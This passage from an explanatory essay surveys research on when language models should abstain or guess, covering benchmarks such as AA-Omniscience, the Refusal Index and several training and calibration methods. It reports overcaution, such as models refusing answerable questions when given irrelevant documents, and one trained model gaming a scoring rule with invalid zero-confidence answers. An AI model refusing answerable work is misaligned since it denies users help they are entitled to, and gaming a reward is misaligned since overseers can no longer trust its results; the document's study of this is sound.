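The researchers attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and about a quarter to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. This shows that they found something inside Gemma that controls abstaining, but it is less clear that it is confidence. They built the intervention from cases that differed in the strength of Gemma's tendency to answer rather than abstain, so it may have changed that tendency and not Gemma's estimate of being right.

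In Phase 4, the researchers prompted the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. A model that was 80% confident and followed this instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining once the threshold passed 80%. The last column shows the threshold at which each model actually switched.

| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Equally likely to answer or abstain in Phase 2 | Weight on own confidence in Phase 4 | Switching threshold at 80% confidence |
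| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38.5% | 0.66 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 67.5% | 1.49 | 67% |

A model that treated its confidence and the threshold as on the same scale would give its confidence a weight of 1. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, so a rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only 0.66 points in the threshold. When it was 80% confident and the prompt told it to answer if it was more than 60% confident, it would abstain more than half the time. GPT-4o gave its confidence too much weight but started with a strong bias towards abstaining, so it was also too cautious when it was 80% confident. Only DeepSeek came close to following the instruction.

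Gemma's result also depends on the prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. Gemma had answered freely in Phase 2, but it became too cautious with this paraphrase.

In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstaining even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. But it predicted accuracy less well than token probabilities did. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% for token probabilities. The models therefore seem to abstain partly based on a self-assessment that is only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

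Kumaran and colleagues studied older models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. Their results are good evidence that some models use confidence to decide when to abstain, but they don't measure how often current models guess when they should abstain.

### When a name seems familiar

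A model can also abstain for reasons that have little to do with whether its answer would be right. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced what happened inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model when it answered or declined questions about people and things. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their findings. The model declines by default, but activation patterns that respond to known names suppress this default. If the name is unfamiliar, the default stays in place and the model declines to answer.

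This works well when a model that recognises a name has also learned the requested fact. But suppose a scientist's name appears in thousands of documents, none of which mentions where she went to school. If a user asks about her school, the familiar name switches off the default and the model names a plausible school. The Anthropic researchers suggested that many hallucinations arise this way.

Separate experiments support the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts in response to questions about unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have refused. This is strong evidence that recognising a name affects whether a model answers,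 but it doesn't show how many hallucinations in ordinary use have this cause.

A model can also recognise a name without having the right facts about it. The forum post extends the experiments to other languages and reports that Gemma 2 2B, when prompted in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. A signal that responds to the tower's name can't detect that mistake, but one that checks the finished answer might.

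## How often do language models guess when they should abstain?

Models vary widely in how often they guess when they should abstain. On a hard test of factual knowledge in late 2026, one leading model gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, while another did so for about 69%. The rate also depends on why the model should abstain.

A model may lack the knowledge to answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. A question may have a false premise ("When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?") or leave out something essential ("How long is the flight?"). Or nobody may be able to know the answer yet ("Who will win the World Cup in 2050?"). "I don't know" is a good reply only to the birthday and World Cup questions. For the other two, a model should point out that Einstein won one Nobel Prize and ask where the person is flying.

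No model should give a straight answer to the questions about Einstein's second prize, the flight or 2050, so a tester can decide in advance which replies count as guesses. When the problem is missing knowledge, whether a model should answer or abstain depends on what it knows. Figures on guessing should leave out refusals of harmful requests, which don't depend on the model's knowledge.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

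In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recognise gaps in their knowledge. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept those that only an expert should be able to answer. For example, models must give the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

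Models answer from memory, without a search tool. The prompt tells them to be clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and anything else scores 0:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

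This puts the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. But the penalty isn't in the prompt, so a model can't infer exactly how cautious it should be.

The test also has a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions a model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A very accurate model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose model A gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and abstains on 20%. Its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. Model B gets 20% right and 20% wrong, and abstains on 60%. Its net score is 0, but its hallucination rate is only 20/80, or 25%. Both gave the same number of wrong answers, and A's answers are more trustworthy, because a quarter of them are wrong compared with half of B's.

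Even an ideal reasoner would have a hallucination rate above zero. Under this scoring, the well-calibrated reasoner from the earlier ten-question example should answer seven questions. It can expect 1.15 wrong answers and three abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 28%. The rate counts every wrong answer as a failure to abstain, even when answering was worth the risk.

### From 4.8 to 54

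When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the strong results of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to greater knowledge.

The best score then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Google's new model. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous leader. Subtracting the net score from this accuracy gives about 40% wrong answers, so Gemini 3 Pro was still guessing on most of the questions it couldn't answer. By March 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, first with 33. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44 at its "high"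 reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings.

Much of Astra's improvement over OpenAI's previous model came from guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at its maximum setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, that drop in hallucination rate would add about 16 points to the net score, while a 4-point gain in accuracy would add only 6 to 8.

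In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and most models score lower as a result. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the standings from the start of November with a score of 54.

The table compares some models from the launch with two from the new version. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published figures, with rounding.

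| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

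The rise from 4.8 to 54 is not an exact measure of progress, because the questions changed. It probably understates the improvement, since most models score lower on the new set, though Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46. There is little sign that developers trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differ by an average of 0.2 points.

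Fable 5.1 and Carbon also show that models can differ in caution as much as in knowledge. Fable answers more questions correctly and would score higher if wrong answers carried no penalty, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one.

Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It isn't in the top three for accuracy or net score. Third place on net score is 46, which a model with a 4% hallucination rate would reach by getting about 48% of the questions right. Argon therefore probably got no more than 48% right, gave wrong answers to between 2% and 4%, and abstained or was only partly right on at least half. That would be impressive if it knew few of the answers it withheld, but overcautious if it knew many of them.

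Developers who want to rank well in the company's overall ranking have a further reason for caution. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in that ranking and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under the net score, model A, with 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% abstained, should answer one more question if it is more than 50% confident. Under these weights, the threshold is about 77%. Even a right answer raises A's hallucination rate slightly, because its wrong answers then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

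### Refusing often and refusing well

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, even if it can't tell which ones it would get wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the September standings, 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have come fourth out of 36 at the launch. No model tested then refused more than 58% of the questions.

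*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Refusal Index to separate good judgment about when to refuse from a general reluctance to answer. The index is the correlation between two rankings of the same questions, one by how likely the model is to get each question wrong and the other by how likely it is to refuse it. It is 1 if the rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

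Here are three invented models facing the same four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Refusal Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | | |
| Model C refuses | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 5% | 1 |
| Model D refuses | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 1 |
| Model E refuses | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0 |

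D and E refuse equally often, but only D's refusals help predict which questions it would answer incorrectly. C refuses far less often than D but has the same index because it ranks the questions in the same order.

A tester can't observe these chances directly, because when a model refuses a question, nobody sees whether its answer would have been wrong. Pan and colleagues instead estimate the index from the refusal rates in two ordinary runs of a test. Across 16 models and five sets of questions, the index stayed stable when refusal rates changed, and it ranked the models consistently regardless of how accurate they were or how often they refused. Some models that did well on factual questions were unreliable in what they refused.

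The index doesn't measure where a model sets its threshold. Model C has a perfect score, yet it will answer question 4 more than nine times out of ten and nearly always be wrong. Someone choosing a model needs to know both how well its refusals track its errors and how readily it refuses. A developer might find C easier to fix than E, since C's refusal rates are already in the right order and only need to be higher.

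### Questions that have no straight answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a single correct answer, so the test covers only missing knowledge. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also covered the other reasons to abstain in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or subjective answers, and questions on which the model's information was out of date. They tested 20 models and concluded that abstention was an unsolved problem.

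Making models larger helped little. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that the larger models in their test knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Developers train these "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before they answer. This has greatly improved their results in mathematics and science, but it made them worse at abstaining even in those subjects.

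This is surprising, because working through a problem carefully is a good way to notice that it can't be solved. The most likely explanation is that developers mostly train models on problems that have answers, and reward them for finding those answers. Suppose someone asks when a train travelling at 60 miles an hour will arrive, but doesn't give the distance. A model that has always been rewarded for producing a number may assume a distance and answer anyway. Extra thought helps Una, because her formula either is or isn't a tautology, but it can't supply the train's missing distance.

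*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports the finding and makes the explanation more plausible. It cites Song, Shi and Zhao as also finding that reasoning models are weaker at abstaining. Its own experiments indicate that these models have an internal sign that a problem is unsolvable, but often don't act on it. If so, the training has not stopped them from noticing, in some sense, that the distance is missing, even when they go on to answer.

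All these studies date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Astra reasons before it answers and has roughly half its predecessor's hallucination rate, so reasoning models can learn to guess less. The amount of reasoning seems to make little difference to Astra's score, which was 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. But those results come from questions with definite answers, so they don't show whether Astra would ask for missing information, such as how far the train is going.

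### Irrelevant documents

Many products let a model search for documents before it answers. This should reduce guessing, since the model can look up missing information, but it can also make a model abstain when it could have answered correctly. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that can correctly answer when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, but abstains when it is given a passage about the monobob, a bobsleigh event at those Games.

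They first asked models each question many times to find out which answers they already knew. Then they repeated the questions with short extracts from documents. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model:

| Extracts supplied | Refused, all questions | Refused, questions it should have answered | Right answers plus proper refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 42.7% |
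| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86.3% |

When given no extracts, the model hardly ever refused to answer, though it got more than half the questions wrong. When given ten irrelevant extracts, it refused over a third of the questions, and about half of those refusals were on questions it should have answered. It was also strongly overconfident in the answers it gave. Including one relevant extract among the ten fixed both the unnecessary refusals and the overconfidence.

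Some of these refusals may be defensible. A person who provides ten documents often wants to know what is in them, so the model should reply that they don't contain the answer, even if it remembers the answer. That reply would be wrong for someone who just wants to know when the Olympics ended.

The experiment also shows that testing a model in only one setting can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. It refused 10.5% of the questions it should have answered when given no document extracts, and 67.8% when given ten irrelevant ones. These were small models answering simple questions, and a good search engine will rarely return ten irrelevant results. Larger models may do better, but testing them without documents wouldn't show whether they do.

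### Long answers and everyday questions

AA-Omniscience can't detect overcaution directly, because an abstention scores 0 whether or not the model knew the answer. To detect it, researchers can make the model answer the questions it skipped, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Their results suggest that under AA-Omniscience's scoring, GPT-4o should have answered most of those questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of AA-Omniscience could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one-third and make refusing everything less attractive, but it still wouldn't show which abstentions were mistakes.

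The marking is also strict about partial knowledge. One example in the instructions to the marking model asks who first proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet (the correct answer). Although this narrows the answer to two people, it counts as not attempted and scores 0, the same as a bare "I don't know". In another example, the correct software version number is "1.5.0". The reply "1.5" counts as wrong, so it would add to a model's hallucination rate, even though most people would call it imprecise at worst.

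These rates also don't show how often models guess in everyday use. The team chose questions that were difficult for leading models, took many of them from American and British sources, and asked them all in English. Ordinary users may rarely ask a model the kind of expert question it can't answer, even if it guesses on half of them. Its rate may also vary by subject. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

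The biggest omission is long answers. The answers in AA-Omniscience are names, dates or numbers, whereas people often ask for an explanation or a summary of someone's life. Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims and is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A model that treated the biography as a single answer, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, would refuse to write it, and the user would lose about 19 true claims to avoid one false one. It would do better to decide claim by claim. If it is 99% sure of most of the biography but only 40% sure of the year its subject married, it can leave out the year or mark it as doubtful. A test of short answers doesn't measure whether a model does this or states the year as confidently as everything else.

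## Can language models be made to abstain at the right times?

To judge a method for making models abstain, we need to know how many mistakes it prevents and how many correct answers it loses. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, training the model, filtering its answers with a second model, and setting a cut-off with a statistical guarantee.

### Announcing the payoffs

The easiest approach is to change only the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model to state its confidence and told it that it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appeared only in the prompt and were not used in training. Under this scoring, the confidence threshold for answering is 1.4/2, or 0.7.

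Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway, so they could count the right answers it had withheld. The table shows results per 100 questions for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. The figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
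| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| Payoff prompt | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. Inviting it to say "I don't know" made it withhold more than half of its right answers. The same invitation led Meta's Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

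The payoff prompt was less drastic, but the method in the last row of the table did slightly better still. It ignores payoffs, ranks the answers by the model's stated confidence and shows the top 56%. Zong and colleagues report that their prompt beats this method by an average of 28.7% across three models. They measure the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of the benefit came from Llama, the weakest model, where the prompt scored 78% higher. It scored 16% higher with a small Gemini model and 8% lower with GPT-5 mini.

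When GPT-5 mini wasn't asked for its confidence, it answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% of its answers were wrong instead of 36%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn the most reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In this method, the model also states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and its reward is reduced by the squared difference between that number and the usual reward (the Brier score).

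Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward depends on the confidence it states:

- Stating 0.6: 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6²) = 0.504 − 0.144 = 0.36
- Stating 0.9: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9²) = 0.594 − 0.324 = 0.27

A model that honestly states a probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², which rises with p. The model therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

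Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. With the logarithmic rule in place of squared error, a model that is right half the time and honestly reports 50% confidence averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. In a simple guessing game, Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic rule gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On ordinary questions, training with the logarithmic rule didn't produce this behavior, though accuracy was slightly lower.

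Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to vary how uncertain the model would be. On test questions of the same kind, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. In mathematics, it answered 72.7% correctly instead of 72.9%, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26.

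Some of the improvement came from having the model write about its doubts before stating a number. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this step, its calibration error rose to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

RLCR teaches a model to attach a probability to its answer, but this helps little when the question is faulty. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The best reply is that y is undefined.

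Their training rewards that explanation. A second model checks whether the explanation matches a reference version.

| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Being able to explain a refusal changes when refusing is worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an answerable question correctly. With the right explanation, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that the question is unanswerable passes 60%. Without that explanation, the threshold is 83%.

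After training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, refused 52.2%. The Qwen model's accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%.

That rise came with a loss of accuracy on answerable questions. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training, the model almost never refused answerable ones and got 67.5% of them right. Including the unanswerable questions led the model to refuse 20.4% of the answerable ones and to get about ten fewer right per 100.

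The reward also favors guessing when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, because a wrong guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. This training can teach a model to notice faulty questions, but it discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer.

### Letting a second model decide

Another approach is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and trivia questions. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0.

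To train the selector, the researchers had the original model give four answers to each of 2,000 questions. They then trained a copy of the model to predict which of these 8,000 answers were right, and used 500 more questions to convert its scores into probabilities. The system shows a new answer only if its estimated probability of being right is above the threshold. For comparison, they also had the original model judge its own answers, and used the same 500 questions to rescale its scores.

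The reinforcement learning used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the tests used 0.65 and 0.85, which that training had not included. These are the combined results for the two test thresholds:

| Method | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning (best version) | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
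| Original model's own check, rescaled | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Per 100 questions, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, while the selector allowed 26 right answers and between four and five wrong ones. Losing about 19 right answers to avoid about 30 mistakes raises the score, because the penalty for a mistake is nearly twice the credit for a right answer at a threshold of 0.65 and almost six times the credit at 0.85. The selector's advantage in coverage came mostly from the higher threshold, at which the original model's own check allowed only two of 2,000 answers.

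The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues trained four versions three times each, and changes that helped in one run often hurt in another. This may be partly because the size of the penalty for a wrong answer has an effect only when at least one of the responses compared in training is an abstention. The training compares several responses to the same question and strengthens those that score above the others. If all of them are answers, a right one scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, so the difference is exactly 1 point at every threshold t.

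Reinforcement learning might still be able to teach abstention. Each run used only 504 questions, and in the group's earlier experiments, a reward that penalised mistakes did much better than one that only rewarded right answers. But the selector also trained faster, taking about 40 minutes per run instead of two hours.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

A selector's threshold is only as good as its estimated probabilities. Conformal abstention avoids relying on them by using only the order of the scores. Here is how it works with 99 calibration questions whose answers are known:

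1. Have the model answer all 99, and give each answer an uncertainty score, such as one based on its token probabilities.
2. Decide what share of future questions the model should answer, say 60%.
3. Sort the scores from least to most uncertain, and make the 60th the cut-off.
4. Answer a new question if its score is no higher than the cut-off. Otherwise say "I don't know".

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls at or below the cut-off in 60 of them, so the model has a 60% chance of answering. This holds even if the scores have nothing to do with accuracy.

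Users care more about how many of those answers will be right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, derive a lower bound for this. Suppose the model got 49 of the 99 questions right, and 40 of those 49 answers scored at or below the cut-off. By the same reasoning about places in the order, a future right answer has at least a 40/50 chance of getting through. Bayes' theorem then gives

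(0.80 × 49/99) / 0.61 = 0.65

The 0.61 is the upper limit on the chance of answering, which the general formula puts slightly above the chosen 60%. So at least 65% of the answers given should be right, though the model would withhold nine of the 49 right answers. If the scores were useless, the model would give only about 30 of the 49, and the lower bound on accuracy would fall to 0.49, no better than when it answers everything.

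The second guarantee is weaker than Xu and colleagues claim. They treat 49/99 as the model's true accuracy, but it is an estimate from 99 questions and will typically be off by about five percentage points. So the bound on correctness is approximate unless the calibration set is large.

An earlier conformal method, by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, counting those the model declines to answer. If the limit is 5% and the model answers only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong.

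Better uncertainty scores let more right answers through. Xu and colleagues base their score on the model's internal state as it answers. They measure how much the layers thought to store facts contribute to that state, how far those layers change its direction, and whether the resulting state is more like those behind past right answers or past wrong ones. A small program combines these measurements with the token probabilities. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 71% and 86% of the time on six sets of questions, compared with 53% to 71% for token probabilities alone. On average, 75% of the answers it let through were right. But building the score used 80% of each set, so a developer would need many answers already marked right or wrong.

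Both guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. A hospital that calibrated a model on trivia would break this assumption as soon as staff asked about drug doses. Users would also break it if they learned what the model was good at and began asking it harder questions. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees apply only on average across questions. A model that answers 60% of questions overall might answer 90% in history and 30% in chemistry, with different error rates in each.

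### What carries over to new subjects

Since users rarely ask only the kind of question that a developer trained on, several of these studies also tested their methods on different sets of questions:

| Method | Measure | Familiar kind of question | New sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.21 |
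| Learned selector | Right answer ranked above a wrong one | 85% | 79% |
| Learned selector | Wrong, of answers given | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | Unanswerable questions refused, before and after training | 9%, 68% | 30%, 40% on one set; 82%, 91% on another |

The selector's two rows show that on the new set, NQ-Open, it could still tell better answers from worse ones, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, fewer than 35% of the answers it let through should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. Its average score was −0.012, so abstaining on every question would have done better.

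Strict marking explains part of this. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer. A reviewer, using suggestions from ChatGPT, found 19 correct responses to NQ-Open questions that had been marked wrong under this rule. Correcting the marks raised the average score to −0.004, too close to zero to say whether the selector was better or worse than always abstaining.

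Because the ranking mostly carried over to the new subject, a few hundred marked questions from that subject might be enough to correct the selector's probabilities. Terven and colleagues deliberately kept the old conversion, so they didn't test this. Conformal abstention would also need calibration questions from the new subject.

RLCR's improvement carried over, but its stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well, with an error of 0.24. For calibration, the choice between training the answering model and training a separate judge may therefore matter less than whether the training includes the kind of question users will ask.

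Results from a single new test can also be misleading. On a set of common-sense questions, every method got about 90% right. The ordinary model looked well calibrated because it nearly always gives a confidence between 85% and 100%, but it would have given the same confidence on questions it mostly got wrong.

### A phrase or a judgment?

A model might learn to say "I don't know" more often without learning to weigh its chance of being right against how bad a mistake would be. If it did weigh them, it should abstain more often when a mistake would be worse.

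Zong and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini in a separate set of runs. Raising the announced penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.7 to over 0.99, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. They also offered 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a right answer. The model should then have abstained every time, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right.

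The models that Terven and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning responded just as weakly. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by about two percentage points. Coverage fell by about as much in a version trained with a reward that did not depend on the requested threshold.

In Abstain-R1, Liang and colleagues tried skipping the first stage of training, in which the model imitates worked examples, and used only reinforcement learning. The resulting model refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation for only 8.5% of them, so it had mostly learned to refuse without learning to say what was wrong. It wasn't refusing at random, though, because it refused only 12.5% of answerable questions. The untrained model also did much better with five examples in its prompt, one of them a refusal. It then refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions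 and correctly explained 44.4%. The model apparently already had much of the ability, and the example showed it when to use it.

Models can thus learn which questions call for caution without learning how much caution a given penalty requires. To set the amount of caution, it is safer to have a program compare the model's confidence with the threshold, as the selector does. The program will apply a threshold of 0.99 exactly, even if the confidence it receives is imperfect.

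### When a probability serves better than a refusal

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with training that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. When both models had to answer every question, each got 62.1% right, but the calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.31 for the model trained to abstain and 0.03 for the RLCR model. Under the abstention scoring, the best choice depended only on whether the chance of being right was above 0.5, so training didn't reward the model for distinguishing 0.6 from 0.95. The comparison is a little harsh because that model wasn't trained to state a confidence, but it shows that training a model to abstain teaches it much less about how confident to be than RLCR does.

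A stated probability is also easier to adjust than a refusal. Someone who finds that a model's "90%" is right only 70% of the time on tax questions can treat it as 70%. Probabilities also help to combine answers. When RLCR's model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than taking a majority vote.

These advantages depend on the question having an answer. If a model invents a value for y and adds "5% confident", the user knows not to rely on the result but may not realise that the problem never defined y. A reply that points this out lets the user supply the value and ask again.

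## Should an adviser who has an estimate ever keep it back?

An adviser who withholds an estimate needs a different kind of reason from a reasoner who abstains because it has no good answer.

The argument for sharing an estimate is that the listener has to decide with or without it. Suppose a boss can spend $100,000 on a project that will bring in $200,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The boss gives it a 60% chance of working and expects to gain $20,000. An employee who knows about a fault in the design gives it 30%, which means an expected loss of $40,000. If the employee says "I don't know", the boss will go ahead. Sharing the 30% estimate would stop the project even if the boss didn't fully accept it, as long as it lowered the boss's own estimate below 50%.

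### Staying out of trouble

Yudkowsky wrote on X that advisers should first decide whether they are trying to improve someone's picture of reality or to avoid getting into trouble. He said that these are different tasks, and that an adviser who can't do both has to choose which matters more.

One way to tell the motives apart is to imagine giving the estimate anonymously. If the employee would slip an unsigned note with "30%" on it under the boss's door, he is withholding the estimate to protect himself. An adviser who would still keep quiet must think the number itself would do harm.

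It can still be reasonable for an employee to keep an estimate back to protect himself. If he gets no credit for a right guess and blame for a wrong one, he has reason to stay silent unless he is certain. But the boss created that incentive, and it leaves the boss without estimates. A boss who wants them could record them and score them over many decisions.

Yudkowsky's distinction also leaves out some reasons for silence. A doctor may keep back a prognosis because the patient has asked not to hear it, and a lawyer may keep back an estimate that depends on another client's secrets. Neither is trying to stay out of trouble, though both leave the listener less informed.

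### When the listener knows as much

Some advisers keep quiet because they have nothing to add. A commenter on the LessWrong rerun argued that adjusting his own estimate towards Yudkowsky's "10 to 1000" would add only randomness if Yudkowsky knew no more about the apple tree than he did. Another replied that two people with the same information should still move towards each other's estimates if each thinks the other reasons at least as well.

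The reply is right if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose two people guess a dog's weight from the same photograph, each is typically off by 10 pounds, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their guesses will typically be off by about 7 pounds. If either keeps quiet, they lose this improvement, even though both saw the same thing.

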